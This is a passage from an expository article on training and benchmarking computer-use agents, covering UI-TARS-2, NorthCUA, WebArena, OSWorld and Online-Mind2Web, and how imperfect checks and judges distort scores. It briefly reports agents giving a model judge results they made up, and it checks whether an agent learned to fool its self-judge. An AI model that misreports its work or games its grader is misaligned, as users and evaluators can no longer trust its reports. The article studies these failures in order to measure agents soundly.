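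Researchers have also built working copies of public websites. One agent explores the original and writes a local version with its own database. A second agent tests the copy, for instance by editing a record, saving it and reloading the page to check that the change was kept. Researchers could use this method to build a clinic's booking site with invented patients. An agent could then practice moving thousands of appointments without affecting real patients, and researchers could restore the calendar after every attempt.

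### How ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2

Training usually has three stages: pretraining, imitation of good trajectories and reinforcement learning. ByteDance repeated these stages, using each version of the model to produce data for the next. It added the best new trajectories to the imitation data and the weaker ones to the broader pretraining data.

ByteDance built its agent on one of its own language models, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. It continued the model's pretraining on software tutorials, recorded trajectories and other material. Most recordings show what people did but not why, so ByteDance installed a recording tool on people's own computers and had them say their thoughts aloud as they worked. The group included both experts and people new to the task, and the newcomers' recordings showed how people explore unfamiliar software.

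For the imitation stage, the model proposed each action as it worked, and a person either accepted it or supplied a better one. The recordings therefore included situations caused by the model's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss.

Reinforcement learning used several kinds of tasks, including these:

| Practice tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Research questions to answer by browsing | A model compares the answer with the known one |
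| Tasks on 690 websites | UI-TARS-2 judges the attempt from its text history and last five screenshots |
| Small browser games | A program reads the score or level |

ByteDance had neither checkers nor known answers for the 690 websites, so it had the model itself judge whether attempts succeeded. On 300 attempts that people had labeled, the judge scored 83.8 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both accepting failures and rejecting successes, and it accepted failures too often. Performance still improved, and when the researchers inspected the rewards, they found no substantial sign that the model was learning to fool the judge. They suggest that mistakenly rewarding a failed attempt does limited harm because the attempt still contains many correct steps.

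ByteDance used a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*₁, 1 + *ε*₂) · *A*).

The advantage *A* measures how much better an attempt went than expected. The ratio *r* is the probability the new model gives to a piece of the attempt, divided by the probability the old model gave it. Training raises *r* when *A* is positive and lowers it when *A* is negative. The clip function keeps *r* between the two limits, which removes the incentive to change the model too much at once.

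PPO needs a second model that predicts, partway through an attempt, how much reward the attempt will earn. In early experiments, this model often predicted higher rewards for attempts that earned less. ByteDance therefore trained it on its own first, and the agent then earned higher rewards throughout training. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a second model. In ByteDance's tests, agents trained with GRPO earned less reward than those trained with PPO, and their training was less stable.

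ByteDance trained separate copies of the model for browsing, general website tasks, games and tool use, then took a weighted average of their parameters. Training on all the tasks together would have been unstable and expensive. The combined model did almost as well in each area as the copy trained for it.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
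| OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6% | 73.3% |

The model practiced screen control mostly in a browser, so its gains on desktop and phone tasks suggest that some of what it learned carried over. Still, it had most of its ability before this last stage.

### How NorthCUA learned longer tasks

Zhang and colleagues built NorthCUA from three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models, with between 9 and 397 billion parameters. They trained each size in three stages:

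| Stage | Data | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad practice | Over 100,000 trajectories with more than 4 million steps, plus about 40,000 grounding examples | A model judge for the trajectories |
| Imitation of long tasks | About 3,000 trajectories with 310,000 steps | A checking program for each task |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks | A checking program for each attempt |

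The long trajectories average about 100 steps each, and successful ones are hard to collect because agents often fail late. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to get more of them. One turns lessons from earlier attempts into written instructions, which a separate agent tests before others use them. The other saves the computer's state at milestones so later attempts can start from there. In one task, the agent had to model a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender. The system saved a version with the structure and equipment in place, then tried different ways of finishing it from there. One left the glass opaque and failed, while two others passed.

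In the last stage, NorthCUA used GRPO. For one task, the agent had to switch the email program Thunderbird to a view sorted by tags, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. Five of eight attempts succeeded. One of the failures hid the whole toolbar that contained the button, which looked like a reasonable result but left the wrong setting saved. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average was 5/8, so the attempts differed from it by

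success: 1 − 5/8 = +0.375

failure: 0 − 5/8 = −0.625.

These differences take the place of PPO's advantage.

This table gives NorthCUA-Pro's full-completion scores after each stage. OSWorld-Verified and WebArena-Verified are repaired versions of earlier tests, and OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks.

| After | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad practice | 75.8% | 9.3% | 69.1% |
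| Imitation of long tasks | 85.9% | 27.3% | 69.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 30.6% | 73.9% |

Imitating long, verified trajectories helped most on the desktop, where it almost tripled the completion rate on the longer tasks. On websites, NorthCUA-Pro gained more from reinforcement learning than from imitation, while the smallest model gained 9.2 points from imitation and only 3.0 from reinforcement learning. Each stage added both new data and more training, so comparing stages can't separate the effects of individual changes, such as the saved milestones or the stricter checks.

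NorthCUA-Pro completed 583 of 764 tasks on a single website (76.3%) but only 17 of 48 that involved more than one (35.4%). Some drop is expected because cross-site tasks have more chances to fail. If each were equivalent to two independent single-site tasks, the agent would complete about 0.763² = 58% of them. The actual rate is well below that, even allowing for the small number of tasks. Carrying information from one site to another is probably part of the difficulty, though the individual steps may also have been harder. In the dentist errand, for example, the agent has to carry the new time from the clinic's website to the webmail.

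### Why sparse reward is no longer fatal

UI-TARS-2 and NorthCUA still get most of their reward at the end of a task, as the MiniWoB agents did. What has changed most is how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. For eight attempts with a success rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

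| Success rate | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Tasks that are too easy waste as much effort as tasks that are too hard. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues had the model attempt each candidate task at least five times and kept the tasks it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. ByteDance made its games harder as the model improved and discarded research questions that the model could answer from memory or with a single search.

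Running many machines in parallel gives an agent more successes to learn from when its success rate is low. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) and updated the model as soon as enough attempts had finished, without waiting for the slowest. If an attempt takes ten minutes, an invented but plausible figure, 3,000 machines can make 432,000 attempts a day. At a success rate of 1%, that gives more than 4,000 successes a day, compared with one or two on a single machine. But even thousands of machines would not be enough for an agent that clicks at random on a long form.

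Agents still have difficulty learning from long tasks, because a single reward after 100 steps doesn't show which step caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more informative feedback during the task could help, which would require checking intermediate results as well as the final state.

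## How is success measured, and when do scores mislead?

Researchers score finished agents with the same kinds of checks they use to reward agents in training. An agent's score is too low if a check rejects correct work and too high if it accepts unfinished work. The type of test partly determines which error is more common.

| Type of test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an agent's actions with a recorded human run, as in Mind2Web | Whether the agent picks a sensible next step on many real pages | Other correct ways to do the task |
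| Copies of websites on the researchers' own machines, as in WebArena | Whether the agent finished the task, since a program can inspect the site's data | Most of the web's variety, and its faults |
| Live websites, as in WebVoyager | Whether the agent copes with the web as it is now | Changes in a site's database, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Virtual machines, as in OSWorld | Work that involves several programs and files | Any task for which nobody has written a setup and a check |

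Comparing an agent's actions with a recording works badly for whole tasks, as SeeAct's very low score against Mind2Web's recordings showed. Testing agents on copies of websites avoids this problem, but the copies run more smoothly than the real web. When *WAREX*, by Kara and colleagues, added simulated common website failures to WebArena and two other tests, success rates dropped significantly.

### WebArena

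Zhou and colleagues chose which kinds of site to copy by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They built a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store, and filled them with data from real websites. Agents could also use a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Scripts reset the sites so that every agent starts under the same conditions.

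WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with about three versions of each. Some are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should report that it can't do them. Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds per task on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%.

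For questions, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match or certain words, or it has GPT-4 decide whether the meaning is the same. For tasks that change something, it inspects the website. One task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC", and the check has four steps:

1. Find the address of the latest post.
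2. Confirm that the address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum.
3. Open the post and read its text.
4. Confirm that the text contains "a car in NYC".

A post in the right forum that reads "Do I need a car in New York City?" does what the user wanted but fails the last step, while "I just sold a car in NYC" passes, although it isn't a question. In the dentist errand, a correct email to Sam would also fail if the check looked for "09:30" and the agent wrote "half past nine".

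### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to a whole computer, with 369 tasks in browsers, office software and other desktop programs. A configuration file prepares the virtual machine for each task, for instance by opening a document. After the agent stops, the test software collects the relevant files or settings and runs a scoring function on them. OSWorld has 134 different scoring functions, compared with five in WebArena.

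People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how the programs work. The human score was not the highest possible score, and the best agents have since exceeded it on a repaired version of the test.

OSWorld's checks also rejected correct work. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which were separated by an empty line. Selecting both paragraphs together changes the empty line too, while selecting them one at a time leaves it alone. Both methods follow the instruction, but the original check accepted only one result. Another task was to join two spreadsheet files, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row.

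### Repairing the checks

XLANG Lab, the group that maintains OSWorld, had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. Users still reported about 300 problems. In July 2025, after about ten people had worked on them for two months, the group released a repaired version, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The problems included:

- **Changed websites.** One task required a file export that an internet speed-test site had since removed.
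- **Blocked access.** Some websites showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.
- **Vague instructions.** A request for a green background did not specify which green.
- **Bad timing.** The setup script sometimes moved the cursor before a document had loaded, so the task started in the wrong state.
- **Unexpected solutions.** The researchers had marked a request to customize the background of a code editor as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it.

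Where possible, XLANG Lab fixed the check without changing the task, to keep old and new scores as comparable as it could. It then retested the leading agents, and the best completed 60.76% of the tasks. The announcement gives only the scores after the repairs, so it doesn't show how much of the rise since 2024 came from better checks and how much from better agents.

The effect is clearer for WebArena. For *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's corrected version, people reviewed all 812 tasks and their checks. Agents must return answers in a fixed format, and the software converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them. In a task about monthly orders, for example, "Jan" and "January" now count as the same month. The new version also removes some false passes, because the original could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data it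 was supposed to report. The paper *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer wrong rejections for one baseline agent.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the original checks' errors on a more recent model. GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, in four setups. In each setup the model kept structured notes on its progress, and in two it also received written guidance on how to do similar tasks. People then reviewed every run that the automatic check had marked as failed.

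| Setup | Passed the original check | Successful after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Notes and guidance, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Notes and guidance, 25 steps | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The automatic check marked between 9 and 14 successful runs as failures in each setup, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the worst case, it rejected about a quarter of the agent's successful runs. But the reviewers looked only at runs the check had failed, so they could not find runs it had wrongly passed, and the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

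For many tasks, WebArena-Verified checks for a particular request in a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. This lets researchers rescore old runs without restarting the websites, but it fails an agent that reaches the same result through an API, because the browser never sends the request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which compares a browser agent with one that can use APIs, therefore kept WebArena's older checks of the website's final state, along with the corrected instructions.

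### Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that agents were that good. They built a very simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

They then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, starting from the two-year-old Mind2Web dataset. They examined 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related dataset and added 75 new ones. The final test has 300 tasks on 136 websites, excluding sites with strong protection against bots. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks.

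Six agents attempted the full set. Each started on the right website and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The last two columns show results from WebJudge, a model judge running on OpenAI's o4-mini that Xue and colleagues developed.

| Agent | Success, graded by people | Success, graded by WebJudge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
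| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Reported WebVoyager scores had been close to 90% for both Operator and Browser Use. SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, did slightly better than three of the newer agents.

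Some of the drop may be due to Online-Mind2Web's harder tasks and far larger number of websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* offers a closer comparison because it revised WebVoyager itself, with clear rules for stating and grading tasks. Operator scored 68.6% on the revised version, so loose rules and lenient grading probably account for a good part of the earlier scores.

### How reliable are model judges?

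WebVoyager's own model judge was one source of lenient grading. It took the agent's final reply into account, and agents sometimes reported results they had made up. Xue and colleagues found that this judge agreed with people on only 71.3% of Browser Use's runs, compared with the 70% agreement it would have reached by failing every run.

WebJudge first lists the requirements stated in the task. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the useful ones. Finally, it decides whether those screenshots and the list of actions show that the agent met every requirement. It ignores the agent's final reply, so an agent would get no credit just for claiming to have emailed Sam.

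WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs on average, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. That gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement rate because opposite errors cancel out. For Operator, WebJudge and people disagreed on about 49 of 300 runs, but their success totals differed by only nine, which means WebJudge rejected about 29 successes and accepted about 20 failures. WebJudge is accurate enough to estimate an overall score, but much less reliable for deciding whether a single run succeeded.

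Judges also disagree with each other. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave five models the instruction and final screenshot from runs on three desktop tests and asked them whether each task was done. The models matched the test's own verdict in 68% to 79% of cases on OSWorld and 82% to 91% on macOSWorld, a similar test for Apple computers.

To measure agreement between two judges, Sumyk and Kosovan used Cohen's kappa:

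*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often the judges agree, and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. The two strongest judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a kappa of 0.71 on OSWorld, and all other pairs were between 0.59 and 0.66. If both judges passed half of all runs, they would agree half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.71 would mean they agreed on about 86% of runs.

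These figures probably understate how accurate judges can be. All five models were already old in 2026, and some of the errors counted against them may have been mistakes in the tests' own checks. A final screenshot also leaves out a lot. After the dentist errand, it might show an empty inbox but not the clinic's page.

Model judges are more accurate when they have more evidence. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 practice websites and gave a model judge the screenshots, a list of grading criteria and the server's record of every request. People reviewed 120 runs and found that the judge had scored 92.2% of task outcomes correctly, compared with 88.9% for programmed checks. In Wei and colleagues' desktop tasks, programmed checks had been more accurate than the judge. But a judge can't see the server's records when an agent is working on someone else's live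 website.

### How tests age

Live tests also get worse as websites change. By October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues could use only 536 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks:

| Reason for removing tasks | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier researchers had treated them as impossible | 48 | 595 |
| Cambridge Dictionary blocked nearly every visit | 43 | 552 |
| The wording was out of date | 16 | 536 |

They also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years, so that a trip in December 2023 became one in December 2026. The original judge, an early version of GPT-4 with vision, was no longer available, so they used GPT-4o instead.

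The same agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the reduced one. It had passed only 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so leaving them out raised its score by almost nine points. The reduced set is probably a fairer measure of ability, since an agent can't look up a word on a website that blocks it. But Pham-Dinh and colleagues warn against comparing their results with scores on the full set. Another laboratory might also have to remove different tasks, because whether a website blocks an agent depends partly on the agent's network.

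Online-Mind2Web was in better condition. Removing 20 of its 300 tasks, which were on nine websites that blocked the agents, raised the same agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

Tests that run on researchers' own machines last longer, but they can also become hard to run in full. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could not be downloaded. OSWorld's rules let researchers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. An agent that fails all eight and completes 300 others would score 81.3% on the full set and 83.1% without them.

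### Steps, retries and reporting

A higher step limit gives an agent more time to finish and to recover from mistakes. On OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab found that o3's score ranged from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the limit. But more steps don't always help. In Gan and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 with notes alone passed six fewer tasks at 25 steps than at 15, though the difference fell to one task after human review. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the step limit. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, reports both the score and the limit. Its best agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks with up to 50 steps.

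Retries can change a score even more. Suppose that an agent succeeds 60% of the time and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%,

while the chance that all three succeed is

0.6³ = 21.6%.

A developer could truthfully report any of these three numbers. For the dentist errand, 60% is the most relevant, because a failed attempt may already have canceled the appointment.

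Scores also depend on the harness, down to single sentences in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' prompt for their GPT-4 agent initially told it to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that instruction, the agent gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Removing the instruction raised its score to 14.41%. For their WebArena run, Andreux and colleagues added different starting instructions for different categories of task and used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for some of the grading. These choices are defensible, but the result isn't directly comparable with a run that used the original prompts and checks.

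Readers can also credit a score to the wrong system. Steel.dev's public leaderboard for web agents lists a WebArena score of 71.6% for OpAgent. That score came from Gemini 3 Pro combined with a separately trained grounding model, not from OpAgent-32B, the single model the developers later released.

According to XLANG Lab, some people changed OSWorld's tasks to get higher scores. OSWorld's leaderboard now separates results the lab has verified from those developers report themselves. Even honestly reported scores can be ambiguous, because the same label can refer to different sets of tasks. The paper *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation describes one of 258.

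Small differences in scores may be due to chance. For an agent that completes 60% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way. In Gan and colleagues' runs with 25 steps, the agent completed 63 tasks with guidance and 57 without it. It completed 20 tasks only with guidance and 14 only without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Do flawed tests still rank agents correctly?

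A common defense of these tests is that developers mostly need to know which agent is better. If a check wrongly rejects a fifth of every agent's successes, all the scores are too low but the ranking is still correct. *WebArena Verified* describes WebArena's flaws in similarly forgiving terms, as part of "normal benchmark maturation".

Some of the evidence supports this defense. Human review separated two of GPT-5.5's four setups that had been tied, but it did not reverse the order of any. On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge and people both ranked Operator first and Claude 3.7 second, with the other four far behind. WebJudge ranked those four in a different order than people did, but their human scores were within three points of each other.

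The defense is weaker when the agents use different models, because a check may reject one model's successes more often than another's. Xue and colleagues include earlier results for four models on WebArena tasks, graded both by people and by the original checks:

| Model | Success, graded by people | Success, original checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
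| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checks identified the best and worst models correctly but put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. They also reduced Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 22 points to about one. These runs covered only part of WebArena, so the change in ranking may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 24-point drop for Claude and a four-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL.

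WebVoyager was less reliable for comparing agents. Operator and Browser Use had about equal WebVoyager scores, as reported by their developers, but on Online-Mind2Web's harder tasks their success rates differed by 31 points, a twofold difference.

Two tests can also disagree without either being wrong. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tried two versions of an agent, one with a single model for carrying out actions and one with a specialist model for each group of skills. The version with specialists scored higher on WebVoyager (69.2% vs. 65.5%) but lower on Online-Mind2Web (26.1% vs. 33.9%). Only the difference on Online-Mind2Web was statistically significant. WebVoyager mostly involves looking things up on 15 websites, so a developer who used only that test might well have chosen the version that did worse on a wider range of sites.

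## How well do agents do now, and where do they fail?

In late 2026, the best agents complete most computer tasks that take a person a few minutes. They still do not finish most tasks that take a person an hour or more, although they usually get a large part of the work right.

Most of the figures below are for models that their developers have since updated. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the improvements in OpenAI's newest models. The newest agents would therefore probably score a little higher than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did in September.

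### Short desktop tasks

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. People completed 72.36% of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that XLANG Lab has verified on the repaired version, including these:

| Month | Agent | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, a single model | 43.9% |
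| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single model | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a single model | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a combined system | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a single model | 86.0% |

Agent S3's score in December 2025 was the first verified result above the human score, though the agent had ten tries at each task. Single models also passed the human score in April 2026. Developers' own figures are slightly ahead of the verified ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March, according to Future Humanism (2026), and Zhang and colleagues report 88.6% for NorthCUA-Pro.

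The human participants worked on the original tasks, where some checks rejected correct work, so people might score somewhat higher on the repaired version. The gap between the two leading agents is also less certain than it looks, because it is about 15 of 369 tasks, each agent was run once, and Intelligence-Indeed's system could write code as well as click.

### Short tasks on practice websites

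Agents do about as well on short tasks in a browser. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten practice websites modeled on real ones. In one task, the agent has to find a message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, while another found it but chose the wrong reaction. An ordinary test would score both the same. WebStep records which items an agent opens, so Chung and colleagues could tell the two failures apart.

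| Agent (June 2026) | Success | Found the right item | Finished after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

The large models are better at both parts of the job, but their lead is largest in finding the item. This step is often hard because many tasks deliberately include decoys that look the same as the target in search results and differ only on their own pages, for example in who the seller is. Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task and found that most agents' first mistake was usually opening the wrong item. The agents scored similarly on easy tasks, but the gaps between them grew as the search became harder.

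WebStep also makes the task easier by having exactly one item on the site that meets the request, so the agent never has to ask what the user meant.

### OSWorld 2.0

The best evidence on longer work comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it sent one action at a time.

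One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to:

1. Read the company's guide to find the right account codes.
2. Match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account.
3. Find the employee's personal details in an earlier claim.
4. Notice an email that arrives during the work and changes what the claim should contain.
5. Ask the user about an inconsistency that the records can't settle.
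6. Fill in an old web form, attach the documents and submit the claim.

The test's 31 websites, which include email, banking and team chat, run on the researchers' own machines. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Software scores each task by comparing the computer's final state with an average of 27 checkpoints. Most are programmed checks, and a model judge decides about 12% of the total score. Two people completed every task to confirm that it was possible and that the checks were fair.

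These results are from June 2026, with up to 500 steps per task. The top three agents could send several actions in one step.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

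Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, about four times its score of 20.6% here. With only 108 tasks in this test, the margin of error on that score is about eight points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain, but the gap between the two tests is far too large to be due to chance.

A higher step limit would help some agents more than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, had a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 already scored 46.7% with 150 steps and gained nothing between 300 and 500.

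Models also fully completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

### From 55% to 78% in three months

The highest partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 54.8% in June to 77.9% on Yutori's list by early September. Partial scores give credit for unfinished tasks, so this doesn't mean that agents now finish three-quarters of them. An agent could score 78% without finishing any task if it passed 21 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on each one.

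The June results show how loosely the two measures are connected. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, yet Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Opus 4.8 scored 100% on the fifth of tasks that it finished, so its average on the others must have been about

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%.

Most people would have little use for an expense claim that meets 43% of its requirements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts only full completion for this test but includes partial scores in the underlying data.

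The partial scores since June are also hard to compare with each other, because developers have run different versions of the test:

| Model | Partial score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | All 108 tasks, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Offline subset, August release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Offline subset, August release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Offline subset, August release |
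| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Probably Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |

The three offline results come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, and cover only tasks that work without internet access. Yutori lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7%, three points lower than OpenAI does, which gives a rough idea of how much a different version or setting can change a score. OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading in its own report on Fable 5.1. Yutori ranks all of these scores together, and its own model, Navigator n2, comes sixth.

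Other groups change the test further. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent run shell commands alongside screen actions. It also used Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user, while the original researchers had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two roles. These choices may be reasonable, but a higher score under these conditions doesn't show that an agent is better at operating a screen.

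AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), an index of model scores, gives Fable 5.1 a full-completion score of 41.7% for September. That would be 45 of the 108 tasks, about twice the June record. The figure is secondhand and probably reflects Anthropic's modifications, so the true improvement may be smaller. But the leading models' partial scores rose by 15 points or more under different setups, which is hard to explain by changes in grading alone.

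### What small error rates do to long tasks

Part of the difference between short and long tasks comes from errors that carry forward. Without recovery, an agent with a success rate of *p* per step finishes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step,

0.99³⁰ = 74%,

0.99³¹⁸ = 4%.

An agent that finishes three-quarters of OSWorld's tasks could therefore fail nearly all of OSWorld 2.0's, even if it were just as accurate at each step. To finish 90% of 318-step tasks, it would need to get 99.97% of steps right, or make about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

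Claude Sonnet 4.6 took all three of the tests described so far, which makes it possible to work backward from its scores:

| Test | Steps per task | Full completion | Success per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebStep | 14 | 85.3% | 98.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | About 30 | 72.1% | 98.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 253 | 8.3% | 99.0% |

The close match is partly luck, since the tests count steps differently and 30 is a rough average for the test, not a count of this model's steps. But it suggests that length could account for most of the fall from 85% to 8%.

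Task length explains only part of the failure rate, though. If every step were equally likely to fail, a model that completes 13% to 18% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks should complete around 40% of those half as long as the median. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed at most 24% of these, so even the shorter tasks contain something agents find hard.

The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one will meet all 27 only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Here, too, the simple model is wrong. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of about 55%. If it had met each checkpoint independently at that rate, it would have finished fewer than one task in ten million, but it finished one in five. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, probably because some tasks were much easier for it and because one early mistake can cause many checkpoints to fail together.

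Real agents can also recover. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, then notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes. Its chance of finishing becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With mistakes on 1% of steps, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Finishes 30 steps | Finishes 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 93% | 45% |
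| Nine-tenths | 97% | 73% |

Recovering from mistakes makes a modest difference on short tasks and a very large one on long tasks. An agent that repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes will do about as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take and assumes that a repair is always possible.

*OSWorld 2.0* sorted agents' activity into categories and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the budget. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The agents failed most of their tasks, so the low share probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes or fixed them quickly. The researchers expect large gains from more self-checking, although they didn't test an agent designed to do it.

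### What goes wrong during a long task

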